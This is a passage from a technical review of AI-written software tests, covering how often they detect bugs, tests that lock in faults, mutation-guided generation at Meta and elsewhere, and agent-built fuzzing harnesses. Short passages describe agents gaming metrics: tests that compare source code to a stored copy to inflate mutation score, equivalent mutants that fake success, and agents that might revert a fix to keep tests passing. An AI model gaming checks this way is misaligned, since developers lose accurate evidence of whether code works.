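Five models wrote solutions: Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model made 20 attempts at every task, ten from the original description and ten from a version deliberately made incomplete or ambiguous. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so the models wrote 164 × 20 × 5 = 16,400 programs for it. They wrote 233,300 across all four benchmarks.

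To find the faulty programs, the researchers ran each program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs. They also had a model write extra tests to reveal differences, because the benchmarks' own tests miss many mistakes. The expected values in these extra tests didn't matter at this stage.

Some faults were so obvious that almost any test would trigger them. The researchers defined the difficulty of a fault *f* for a set of tests *T* as

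difficulty(f, T) = 1 − (number of tests in T that trigger f) ÷ (number of tests in T)

If 10 out of 50 tests trigger a fault, its difficulty is 0.8. The researchers removed the 43,272 faults with a difficulty below 0.75, then kept only the most difficult one for each task and model.

| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| All solutions from the five models | 233,300 |
| Faulty solutions | 73,785 |
| Faults with a difficulty of at least 0.75 | 30,513 |
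| Most difficult fault for each task and model | 6,066 |

### Choosing tests until coverage stops rising

For each faulty program, a language model wrote a pool of about ten tests. It used the simple prompt that did well against more elaborate test generators in January's comparison, and it received no coverage information. The researchers then built smaller suites from each pool:

1. They picked a test from the pool at random.
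2. They kept it if it raised the suite's coverage, and discarded it otherwise.
3. They continued until the suite had the same coverage as the whole pool.

The result depends on which tests come up first, so they built 100 suites for each fault. They did this separately for statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score, for a total of 606,600 suites per measure.

They scored the suites with two rates. For a set of faults *F*, the fault trigger rate (FTR) and the fault detection rate (FDR) of a suite *T* are

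FTR(T) = (number of faults in F that T triggers) ÷ (number of faults in F)

FDR(T) = (number of faults in F that T detects) ÷ (number of faults in F)

A suite triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does. The researchers averaged both rates over each fault's 100 suites, so if 60 suites trigger a fault, it counts as 0.6 of a triggered fault.

Their definition of detection is generous. If a program returns 5 and the correct answer is 0, a test that expects 3 still counts as detecting the fault, because it flags the output as wrong.

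### Triggered but not detected

The widest gap between the two rates was for GPT-5-mini's 845 faulty solutions to BigCodeBench tasks:

| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 79.3% | 0.8% |
| Branch coverage | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| Mutation score | 77.4% | 1.0% |

On average, the branch coverage suites triggered about 688 of the 845 faults and detected about 6. For the other 682, the suite contained an input that produced a wrong answer, but no test failed.

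Most of the other results had lower trigger rates. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the suites triggered an average of 32.9% of the faults with statement coverage, 38.9% with branch coverage and 32.2% with mutation score. They detected 1.4%, 2.0% and 1.8% of all faults respectively, or about one in twenty of the faults they triggered.

In these averages, branch coverage comes first at both triggering and detecting faults, although the paper's abstract says that mutation testing did slightly better than coverage at both. The averages give the 14 faults from GPT-4.1-mini on NaturalCodeBench as much weight as the 912 from DeepSeek on BigCodeBench. The table below adds averages that weight every fault equally.

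| Measure | Triggered, equal weight for each combination | Detected | Triggered, equal weight for each fault | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% | 37.3% | 1.0% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.6% |

Suites chosen by branch coverage triggered the most faults on either average. Suites chosen by mutation score detected the most only when every fault counts equally, mainly because they did best on BigCodeBench, which supplied 65% of the faults. On MBPP, they triggered fewer faults than suites chosen by either kind of coverage, for all five models. This is surprising, because killing mutants usually takes a more thorough suite than running every statement does, and the paper doesn't explain it.

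The choice of measure mattered little. When Hamidi and colleagues compared suites with the same number of tests, picking tests by any of the three measures did little better than picking them at random.

### Why the tests accepted wrong answers

The models could see the faulty program when they wrote the tests, and Hamidi and colleagues conclude that the models often took its behavior as correct. The simple prompt's repair rounds probably made this worse. A test with the correct expected value fails on a faulty program and goes back to the model, which may then replace the correct value with a wrong one.

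Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the drop in fault detection from 25% to about 14% in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using the same five models and three of the four benchmarks. Fault detection was 25% when models started a new conversation with only the task description, and about 14% when they wrote tests in the same conversation in which they had written a faulty solution.

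Average line coverage did not reflect this difference, since it was between 95% and 99% for every model in both settings. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that they had better expected values rather than better inputs.

Models given both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models given the code alone. They seem to have relied mostly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests didn't close the gap with models given only the description. On MBPP, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better tests than a full description with it.

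Detection was much higher in this experiment than the 1–2% in the main study, even when the model saw the faulty code. One likely reason is that Konstantinou and colleagues limited the repair step to fixing compilation errors, so tests that failed because of a bug could stay as they were. The faults they used were also easier to trigger, so the repair step may explain only part of the difference.

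The same problem occurs with human mistakes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reused the 318 Java methods from their replication study and counted the tests that assert a bug, meaning tests that pass on the faulty method and fail on the corrected one. These made up 3.8% of tests when the models had the faulty method and 0.5% when they had the corrected one. Tests that detected the bug made up 3.0% with the faulty method and 8.5% with the corrected one.

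Models that were better at detecting bugs when given correct code also tended to write more tests that asserted buggy behavior when given faulty code (r = 0.72 between the two shares of tests). A model that follows code more accurately may also copy its mistakes more accurately, which is a reason to doubt that stronger models will solve the problem if they continue to work mainly from the code.

### Hiding the code

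Hamidi and colleagues tried to correct the expected values without changing the tests' inputs:

1. They selected the tests that triggered a fault and removed the assertions.
2. They gave a model the remaining inputs and the task description, but not the program.
3. The model wrote new assertions for the behavior in the description.
4. If a test stopped with a runtime error, the model had up to five attempts to repair it.

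For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points, from just under 2% to just over 8%. It rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, stayed at zero in one and fell in one. The best result was again for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. Those suites had triggered 77.4% of the faults, so the new assertions still missed more than half of the wrong answers the tests triggered.

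For statement and branch coverage, the detection rates did not change in any combination. The researchers say this is because the new assertions left the inputs unchanged. But that is also true of the mutation suites, and better assertions should improve detection whichever measure selected the tests. More likely, the new assertions were never added to the coverage suites, although the paper doesn't say so. The average gain therefore applies only to the mutation suites and doesn't show what the remedy would do for a coverage loop.

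An agent also couldn't use this method as described. The researchers knew which tests triggered a fault because they had the reference solutions. Without them, an agent would have to write new assertions for all its tests, and some of those would wrongly reject correct behavior.

Existing code often has no written description, so Zhao and colleagues had a model read the faulty Java method, summarize its intended behavior, and write tests from that summary without the code. On average, the models detected bugs in 73 of the 318 methods this way, compared with 45 when they worked from the code and 52 when they had both. Removing the code without adding a summary gave 55, so having no method body was better than having a faulty one. The summary can still repeat the bug, because the model derives it from the faulty method.

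### What the description has to contain

If the task description doesn't mention a case, hiding the code won't supply the right answer for it. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied this in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, using small Python tasks whose short descriptions left out some rules. One task was to limit a number to a range, but the description didn't say what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one.

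Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, 30 of which were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing any of them. The researchers varied only what else it received:

| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The same, with a request to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The same, with a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
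| The full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |
| The list without the rules on invalid inputs | 6 |

The full rules also led to fewer false alarms. On three other tasks, the tests written from short descriptions rejected correct code in 33% of the checks, while the tests written from the full rules never did. When the test writer had to guess, it sometimes invented a requirement. For instance, it assumed that converting 0 to a spreadsheet column name should cause an error, although the reference solution returned empty text.

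These results look far better than the 28.6% in the main study, but the comparison favors the written rules because the researchers wrote both the rules and the hidden tests that decided which programs were faulty. The rules therefore included the cases that the programs got wrong. The researchers also ran six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the checksum for book numbers. Tests written from those rules detected every fault, while tests written from short descriptions detected 32%. This makes it less likely that the researchers had picked convenient rules.

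Writing a complete list of rules takes the most work. When a model worked out the rules on its own from the short description, the tests provided only some of the benefit, because its rules left out the same unstated cases. The quality of the expected values therefore depends on how much a person has written down.

Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, turned the fixes for 10 real Java bugs into written business requirements and had five models write oracles from them without seeing any code. The results varied widely between bugs and models. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given a description of each bug and its fix wrote tests that detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 5 for the projects' existing tests. Someone had already found and fixed each bug, so the model's tests could only guard against its return.

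### Hard faults, short programs and smaller models

The 1–2% detection rate applies to a set of faults chosen for being hard, so it doesn't mean that AI-written tests miss 98% of all bugs in AI-written code. Hamidi and colleagues removed 59% of the faults because more than a quarter of the tests triggered them, and then selected the hardest of the rest. Before any were removed, half of the faults produced a wrong answer in at least 34% of the tests, and about 16% produced one in more than 99% of the tests.

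Someone who runs a new program on a handful of inputs and knows the right answers will therefore notice many of its faults. But the researchers measured how easy the faults are to trigger, which is different from how easy they are to detect. If an agent copies its tests' expected values from the program's output, the tests will pass even when a fault affects every input. To measure difficulty, the researchers also used some tests designed to expose differences from the reference solution, so ordinary tests may trigger the same faults less often.

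Some of the faults stem from flawed task descriptions. If a description doesn't say how to sort names that differ only in capitalisation, a program can reasonably sort them differently from the reference solution. This counts as a fault in the study, although the intended answer wasn't available to either the model that wrote the program or the one that wrote the tests. Such cases belong in the study because real requests are often vague too, but better testing alone can't resolve them.

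The programs were also so short that a few tests could cover almost all of the code. In a large project, where whole files may go untested, selecting tests by coverage would probably have a bigger advantage over random selection.

More importantly for coverage loops, the model never saw a coverage report. The researchers used coverage to select from finished tests, while a loop uses it to decide which tests to write next. A loop might produce inputs that trigger more of the faults, but it would not necessarily detect more of them. On BigCodeBench, the tests triggered four out of five of GPT-5-mini's faults and still missed nearly all of them.

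The five models are small or inexpensive, and it is uncertain whether the strongest models of late 2026, which are much more capable, would do better on these faults. Haeri and Ghelichi also tested programs by the larger Claude Opus 4.8. It made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but tests written from the short description detected only 2 of its 11 faulty programs, while tests written from the full rules detected all 11. Sonnet 4.6 wrote these tests too, so the result shows that mistakes in a stronger model's code can be harder to find. It doesn't show how well tests written by a stronger model would find them.

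Current models can find bugs when that is their task. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole code repositories for bugs. The best recovered only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed, but most of the models' other reports described real bugs, according to a panel of language models. The models were relatively good at finding local mistakes, such as a wrong comparison or faulty arithmetic, but found fewer cases of incomplete input handling. An agent that has to produce a passing test suite, however, has a reason to accept the program's output rather than question it.

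### Regression tests that keep a bug in place

As in the shop example, a test with a copied expected value fails once somebody corrects the program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, the October 2026 study, calls such tests fault-enforcing and traces them through later pull requests in the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data).

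The researchers took 145 merged pull requests and prepared the faults as follows:

1. They made small changes to the functions that each pull request had modified, creating 60,780 mutants to serve as faulty versions.
2. They kept a faulty version only if the project's own tests still passed, so that developers might have merged it.
3. They also required that a model could write at least one test to expose the fault when it saw the correct code.
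4. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty version and asked for a test that covered the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass.

They then ran each finished test on both the faulty and the original code.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault (passes only on the faulty code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault (passes only on the original code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
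| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. A generator that keeps only passing tests, like Meta's TestGen-LLM, would discard every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests that passed, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced a fault.

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for whether the user had chosen an optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if this error occurs. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. A reader can easily mistake such a test for a careful check of invalid input.

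These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault. If one pull request in ten had a comparable fault, the others had none, and each received the same number of tests, about 1–2% of all the tests would enforce a fault. The faults were also artificial, and one small model wrote the tests, which nobody reviewed. The study doesn't show how common fault-enforcing tests are in real projects.

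### How long the tests last, and what happens after a fix

The researchers tested how long fault-enforcing tests stay that way by putting the same fault into each later version of the project and rerunning the test. They followed 2,480 pairs of faults and tests through up to 49 later pull requests, over as much as 14 months. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the affected code, so the researchers could no longer insert the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault.

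This persistence is partly a result of the method, because the same test will give the same result on the same fault months later if nobody changes the function. The more informative result is that the projects' own tests rarely caught the faults either, even though developers kept adding tests. A developer's test later detected the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

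The faults could also build up. In a separate simulation, the researchers added faults one at a time, each with its test, as the project developed, until it contained up to 24. By the end, the generated tests still enforced 83–92% of the faults, and other faults almost never changed a test's result.

When a developer corrects one of these faults, the fault-enforcing test fails. The failure looks like a regression, so the developer has to find out whether the correction broke something or the test was already wrong. That may mean examining old changes to both the code and the tests. A coding agent told to keep every test passing might undo the correction, although the researchers didn't test this. A rewrite that happens to remove the fault causes the same test failure, because the old test is still in the suite.

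The researchers recommend checking a test's expected values against the pull request's description before merging the test, and treating a failing test as a possible bug instead of automatically repairing or deleting it. The second recommendation would take a lot of checking, because only 11–14% of the tests that still failed on the faulty code after the model's last turn revealed the fault. The rest also failed on the original code. The share of useful failures would be even lower in a project where most pull requests have no such fault.

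## Loops that aim at mutation score instead of coverage

A test raises coverage by running a new line, even if it would pass whatever that line did. Supporters of mutation testing want to give agents a harder goal, the mutation score, which a test raises only if it fails when the line is changed. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Java program for which a language model wrote tests with 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%.

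A loop that aims at mutation score works much like a coverage loop. The agent writes tests, a tool runs them on a set of mutants, and the agent uses the surviving mutants to decide what to test next. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), which describes a system for updating old tests, distinguishes two kinds of gap. If no test runs the changed line, the suite needs more coverage. If tests run the line but the mutant survives, the assertions are too weak. The suite may also need another input in that case, as in the shop example, where no test used a total of 50.

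### How MutGen uses surviving mutants

MutGen, the system that Wang and colleagues built, writes tests for one Java method at a time with Llama 3.3 70B:

1. It removes the comments from the code and has the model summarize the method in one to three sentences. Some comments in the benchmark are instructions to a programmer, which could lead the model to rewrite the method instead of testing it.
2. A mutation tool called PITest creates mutants by fixed rules and reports which ones the tests killed, which survived and which no test reached.
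3. The prompt lists mutants that are still alive, with the line number, the type of change and the changed code. It asks for tests that look very different from the existing ones.
4. If a test fails, the model gets it back with the error message and six repair rules. One rule covers tests that expected a different value from the one the program returned. It tells the model to put the program's value into the test.
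5. MutGen adds the passing tests to the suite and starts another round. It stops when the mutation score no longer improves much, or after four rounds. In a trial of seven rounds on 20 programs, scores had levelled off after the fourth.

One program in the study checks dates, and for months with 30 days it rejects a date if `day < 1 || day > 30`. A mutant changes `<` to `<=`, so it also rejects the first of the month. With an ordinary prompt, the model tended to test day 0 and days from 2 onwards, which give the same result on both versions. Including the mutant in the prompt gives the model a reason to test 1 April, which only the original program accepts.

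MutGen killed 70% of this program's 30 mutants with its first request and all of them after two rounds. A plain prompt killed 53%, and four rounds of it brought no improvement. But this is a single program, and the plain prompt did much better on average:

| Approach | Branch coverage, HumanEval-Java | Mutation score, HumanEval-Java | Branch coverage, LeetCode-Java | Mutation score, LeetCode-Java |
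|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 93.4% | 69.5% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Plain prompt | 92.8% | 77.9% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| MutGen, one round | 95.8% | 89.5% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

HumanEval-Java contains short exercises, and LeetCode-Java contains harder programming puzzles. EvoSuite, which searches for tests that raise coverage, covered nearly every branch of the puzzles but killed the fewest mutants. Targeting coverage doesn't fully explain this result, because a version of EvoSuite that searches for tests that kill mutants did slightly worse than the standard one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this version is outdated and supports too few kinds of mutant.

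MutGen's lead over EvoSuite is smaller on the full set of exercises than in the table. The researchers left out 56 of the 160 exercises because both tools had killed every mutant in them. Including those exercises would shrink the gap from 20 points to about 13 (20 × 104 ÷ 160).

MutGen's gains come only partly from the mutants. When the researchers switched off one component at a time, the code summary seemed to matter most, though the repairs and the list of mutants also helped.

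### Which mutants survive

After four rounds, MutGen had killed 93.3% of the mutants in HumanEval-Java and 94.7% of those in LeetCode-Java. Of the 178 surviving mutants, 74 were on lines that no test reached. Some of those lines can never run, and the model didn't find inputs that reach the rest.

The other 104 survived even though tests ran the changed line. Wang and colleagues found that the model often failed to identify how a change would affect the program's behavior, especially when the changed variable had little influence on the result. In HumanEval-Java, the largest group of these survivors had a changed comparison limit, like the `>` and `>=` in the shop's code. MutGen killed only 18 of 26 mutants that removed a call to a method with no return value. Such a call may affect something the test doesn't check.

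Some of the surviving mutants may be equivalent mutants, and others survived because the model's tests were wrong. About half of the failing tests were still broken after the repair step. In a sample of 50 of these, 74% had a wrong expected value or the wrong kind of assertion.

### Results with newer models

Researchers need to start each comparison from the same test suite to measure what the extra rounds add, because first attempts vary widely. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five first suites for the same program, and these killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants.

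Otterson therefore saved each first suite and had the model continue from it. In each round, the model received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. The loop stopped after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. Across 20 first suites for four Python programs, the extra rounds killed an average of 78% of the survivors, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 94%. At that average rate, if a first suite killed 60 of 100 mutants, the loop would kill about 31 of the other 40.

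Otterson compared this loop with stopping after the first suite. The experiment didn't include a version in which the model continued without a list of mutants, so it doesn't show how much the list contributed. In the SCATE experiment, just restarting an agent with the same prompt produced a large gain in coverage.

The case for adding a mutation target is clearest when coverage is already close to 100%. Kammler and Sobania (2026), in *Testuary*, have a model write several test suites independently and merge them. One agent then works on the remaining coverage gaps, and a second works on surviving mutants. The merged suites already had 98.7% branch coverage but a mutation score of only 82.9%. The finished suites reached 99.9% branch coverage and a 98.6% mutation score, compared with 87.6% and 68.2% for CoverUp. A loop with a 95% coverage target would have stopped at the merged suites, leaving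 about one mutant in six undetected.

An agent can also cheat on mutation score. A test that compares the source code with a stored copy fails on every mutant without checking the program's behavior. Testuary looks for such tests and removes them.

### Meta's mutants for privacy bugs

PITest makes the same kinds of change in any program. Meta's ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) instead uses a language model to generate bugs of a particular kind. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) gives the example of a bug that lets a message reach people who weren't supposed to see it.

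Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how ACH works:

1. An engineer provides a description of the concern, such as a privacy bug that Meta has already fixed.
2. A model reads a class and its existing tests, then writes a version of the class with a similar bug.
3. ACH keeps this mutant only if it builds and all the existing tests pass, which means that no current test would catch the bug.
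4. A second request asks whether the mutant always behaves like the original. If so, ACH discards it.
5. The model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both versions to confirm this.
6. An engineer reviews the test, with the mutant as an example of what it can catch.

In November and December 2024, Meta ran ACH on Android code from products including Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH used Llama 3.1 70B for all requests.

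| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants judged to behave differently from the original | 4,660 |
| Tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

Foster and colleagues estimate that about 3,900 of the 4,660 mutants behaved differently from the original code. ACH killed about 15% of these, so its tests would have missed most of the simulated privacy bugs. TestGen-LLM's tests killed only 2.4%, but the comparison favors ACH, which wrote its tests for those particular mutants.

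Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) covered no new lines, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them.

Engineers reviewed 191 tests in December 2024 and accepted 73%. The Messenger team accepted 90 out of 100, and the WhatsApp team just over half. The researchers suspect that the two teams have different standards. Reviewers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but accepted many of the others because they tested an awkward special case or added coverage. The rejected tests tended to add no coverage, or to cover only trivial code. So coverage seems to have influenced which tests engineers accepted, even in a trial of mutation testing.

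### From future changes to the current one

ACH writes what *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls hardening tests, which pass on the current code and should fail if a later change introduces a bug. The newer tests that exposed eight real bugs at Meta in the fall of 2025 are catching tests, which are meant to fail on a change an engineer has just proposed.

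The tool uses mutants to look for mistakes in an engineer's new code. For each mistake the engineer might plausibly make, it creates a mutant by adding that mistake to the old version of the code, then writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. It then runs the test on the engineer's new version. If the test fails there too, the engineer may have made a similar mistake.

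Becker and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which treats the engineer's change itself as the mutant and looks for any test that can tell the two versions apart. They compared both methods with Meta's hardening tools:

| How Meta generated the tests | Tests | Failed on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) |
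| Mutants based on the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) |

ACH's tests failed on real changes no more often than tests written for coverage. There were too few failures to rule out a difference, and most failures of any kind are false alarms. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that killing mutants makes a test better at detecting an engineer's next change. Writing tests with knowledge of the change helped much more.

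False alarms are the main drawback of this method. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand to find typical patterns, and judgments by several language models cut the number people had to review by about 70%. Meta (2026) points out that the tests never enter the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. A wrong expected value also can't stay in the test suite and interfere with a later repair.

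### Equivalent mutants and the cost of running tests

No program can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. Foster and colleagues report that typically 10–15% of the mutants from rule-based tools are equivalent. If nobody removes them, even a perfect suite scores only 85–90%, and a loop with a 95% target would continue until its budget ran out. PITest's standard rules are designed to produce few equivalent mutants, which helps explain how MutGen got close to 95%.

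Language models produce more equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code. Foster and colleagues checked 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. In 93 of these, the model had only added a comment, such as one announcing a bug that it hadn't put into the code. These comments also misled the model that checked for equivalence. It found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 21% of the mutants it flagged were not equivalent. Once ACH removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, it found 96%, and only 5% of its flags were wrong. The researchers don't credit the model with any special skill at comparing programs, since most of the mutants either changed the behavior in an obvious way or didn't change it at all.

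Equivalent mutants are a smaller problem for ACH than for a loop with a target score. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, and ACH shows engineers only tests that have killed a mutant, so equivalent mutants waste computing time but not engineers' time. These mutants could be a bigger problem in the system described in *Test vs Mutant* (2026), where one agent writes tests and another writes mutants that should escape them. The second agent could appear to succeed by writing equivalent mutants, which escape every test because they don't change the program's behavior.

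Running the tests also takes a lot of time. Measuring the coverage of 200 tests takes 200 test runs, while running them all on 1,000 mutants takes 200,000. *MIST-RL* (2026), which rewards a model during training for killing mutants, reduces this by running each new test only on mutants that are still alive. If earlier tests have killed 900 of the 1,000, the next test needs only 100 runs. ACH saves time by keeping at most one mutant per class. The extra time was modest on MutGen's short programs, which took an average of 126 to 149 seconds each, compared with about 75 for the plain prompt.

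### Killing mutants while protecting a bug

The most serious objection to mutation score is that using it assumes the current program is correct. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a system that improves code and tests together and starts its mutation step only after every test passes. Otterson's loop removes tests that fail on the current code, treating them as wrong. ACH's prompt describes the original class as correct, and MutGen's repair instructions refer to the program's output as the correct value.

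If MutGen worked on the shop's faulty function, the surviving `>=` mutant would lead it to try a total of 50, the one input that reveals the bug. If the model then wrote a test expecting the right fee, 0, the test would fail because the program returns 5, and the repair rule would change the expected fee to 5. The repaired test would kill the mutant and raise the score, but it would fail if someone later fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can produce wrong expected values.

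This is consistent with Hamidi and colleagues' results on AI-written faults, where the test suites they chose by mutation score detected fewer than 2% of the faults. The small rule-based changes used in mutation testing may also be a poor substitute for the mistakes language models make.

Supporters of mutation score can reply that coverage also takes the program as correct, and can't show whether the tests check anything. Without assertions, the shop's tests at 40 and 60 keep their full coverage, but their mutation score falls from 75% to zero because none of the four mutants causes a crash. A loop that aims at mutation score would have to put the assertions back. This is a good reason to prefer mutation score for regression tests of code that already works. Mutation score doesn't help with code that an agent has just written, because the code's existing behavior may be wrong.

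Mutants can still help there if the expected values come from somewhere else. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, used Codex and Claude Code to add tests for mutants that the original tests had missed. The agents used each mutant to choose an input and the feature's written proposal to determine the expected result. These tests, along with some written to raise coverage, increased the share of mutants killed from 61% to 96%.

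The benchmark's developers had a reference solution for every task, so a correct test should pass. On unverified code, a test based on the written requirements may fail because the program is wrong. The loop would then have to report the failure to someone instead of repairing the test.

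## Fuzzing loops, where a crash reports the bug

A loop that aims at coverage or mutation score needs a person or model to supply the right expected values. Fuzzing avoids this need for one large class of bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Because a program should hardly ever crash, whatever the input, nobody has to work out the correct outputs, and reaching new code can expose a bug directly.

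Modern fuzzers are themselves coverage loops. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski invented in 2014, runs an instrumented build and keeps every input that makes the program do something new. It then makes small changes to those inputs to produce the next ones, without any language model. C and C++ developers usually fuzz with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program on errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as reading past the end of a block of memory.

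A fuzzer produces only raw bytes, so fuzzing a library requires a harness, a small program that turns those bytes into calls to the library's functions. A harness for the shop's code could read the first few bytes as a total and pass it to `shipping_fee`. Most libraries need more preparation, such as creating several objects in the right order. The harness limits which code the fuzzer can reach, and writing one takes time and knowledge of the library. Two systems from 2026 have agents write the harnesses and improve them in a loop. Both systems run the fuzzer and collect coverage automatically. This matters because an agent that is only told to fuzz tends to use the fuzzer poorly, as the Zstandard experiment described later shows.

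### Harnesses for Java libraries

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, divide the work between five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each harness tests one method:

1. The first agent reads the documentation and source code, then writes a report on how to use the method.
2. The second writes a harness from the report.
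3. The third repairs the harness if it doesn't compile.
4. After a fuzzing run, the fourth examines what the harness failed to cover and decides whether to continue.
5. If so, the fifth revises the harness, and the system fuzzes again.

The agents still have to make one judgment about correct behavior: which exceptions a method may legitimately throw. Java methods report errors by throwing exceptions, and a parser is supposed to throw one when its input is malformed. The harness has to catch the legitimate exceptions and let the fuzzer report the rest as crashes. Catching too many would hide bugs, and catching too few would cause false alarms. But this is much easier than predicting the right output for every input.

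Ordinary coverage would give the agents an incentive to call unrelated methods in the same library just to raise the number. Loose and colleagues therefore start recording coverage just before the harness calls the target method and stop as soon as the call ends, which excludes code that runs only during setup.

The fourth agent decides whether to continue by reading the uncovered code that the target method could reach. If that code handles a kind of input the harness never produces, another revision may help. If it needs an outside file, or is a safety check that can never fail, revising the harness would probably waste money. The agent stopped after the first harness for Gson, which reads JSON data, but asked for three revisions for Commons CLI, which reads command-line options. The researchers take this variation as evidence that the agent can recognize when more work is worthwhile. They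 didn't compare its decisions with a fixed number of rounds, so it may sometimes have stopped too early.

They evaluated the system on seven methods, from six widely used libraries, that already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. The new harnesses' coverage was higher than that of the existing ones by a median of 26% inside the target methods, but only 6% across the package. For one library, jackson-databind, the existing harness covered more of the package because it also ran other code after the target method.

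One existing harness for ANTLR, which generates parsers from a grammar, builds a grammar from the fuzzer's input and then calls a second method on it. Building the grammar apparently failed every time, so the second method's coverage stayed at 0%, a serious flaw that a report on the whole package could easily hide. The new harness for that method built valid grammars and reached it.

Each harness took about ten minutes to generate and cost $3.20 on average. In a 12-hour campaign, the harnesses produced 14 crashes, none of them false alarms. The researchers traced the crashes to three previously unreported bugs, two in Commons CLI and one in jsoup. About a kilobyte of malformed HTML could crash the jsoup parser, so an attacker might use it to shut down a service. The paper doesn't report whether the existing harnesses found any of these bugs when they ran for the same time.

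### How FuzzAgent plans its next campaign

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process, this time for C and C++. Starting with only a library's source code, its agents build the library, collect sample inputs and write a first harness. A fuzzing campaign then runs for up to an hour, stopping early if there is a crash or if coverage has barely grown for a minute. If there was no crash, one agent examines the coverage and plans the next harness. Otherwise, another agent investigates the crash.

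FuzzAgent first tries to call as many of the library's public functions as possible. Once it has called 90% of them, or has gone three rounds without calling a new one, it turns to the largest block of branches that has never run. The agent works backwards from this block to find which function calls would lead to it.

The compression library zlib shows why this can take a new harness rather than more fuzzing. An early harness called the function `deflate`, which compresses data. Part of `deflate` handles an optional file header and runs only if the program has already called `deflateSetHeader`. The harness never did, so no fuzzer input could reach that code, although a list of tested functions would show `deflate` as covered. FuzzAgent's coverage report showed both the blocked branch and the unused function. The revised harness set up the compression, added a header and then called `deflate`.

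Lyu and colleagues also ran FuzzAgent without the agent that analyzes coverage, a comparison the TestForge study lacked. Over 24 hours on 20 libraries, FuzzAgent covered 146,508 branches without that agent and 179,619 with it, so coverage feedback raised branch coverage by about 23%. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many bugs FuzzAgent found without the feedback.

### When the harness causes the crash

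A crash shows that something went wrong, but the fault may be in the harness. In one example, a harness for the video library libaom let the fuzzer choose between two image formats. It always reserved only enough memory for the smaller format, so when the fuzzer chose the larger one, libaom read past the end of the image. The crash occurred deep inside libaom and looked like a bug there.

FuzzAgent investigates a crash as follows:

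1. It shortens the harness as far as it can while still reproducing the crash.
2. It runs the harness in a debugger and records the relevant values, such as the image format and the size of each block of memory.
3. It looks up the library's rules for those values, including rules outside the functions involved in the crash.
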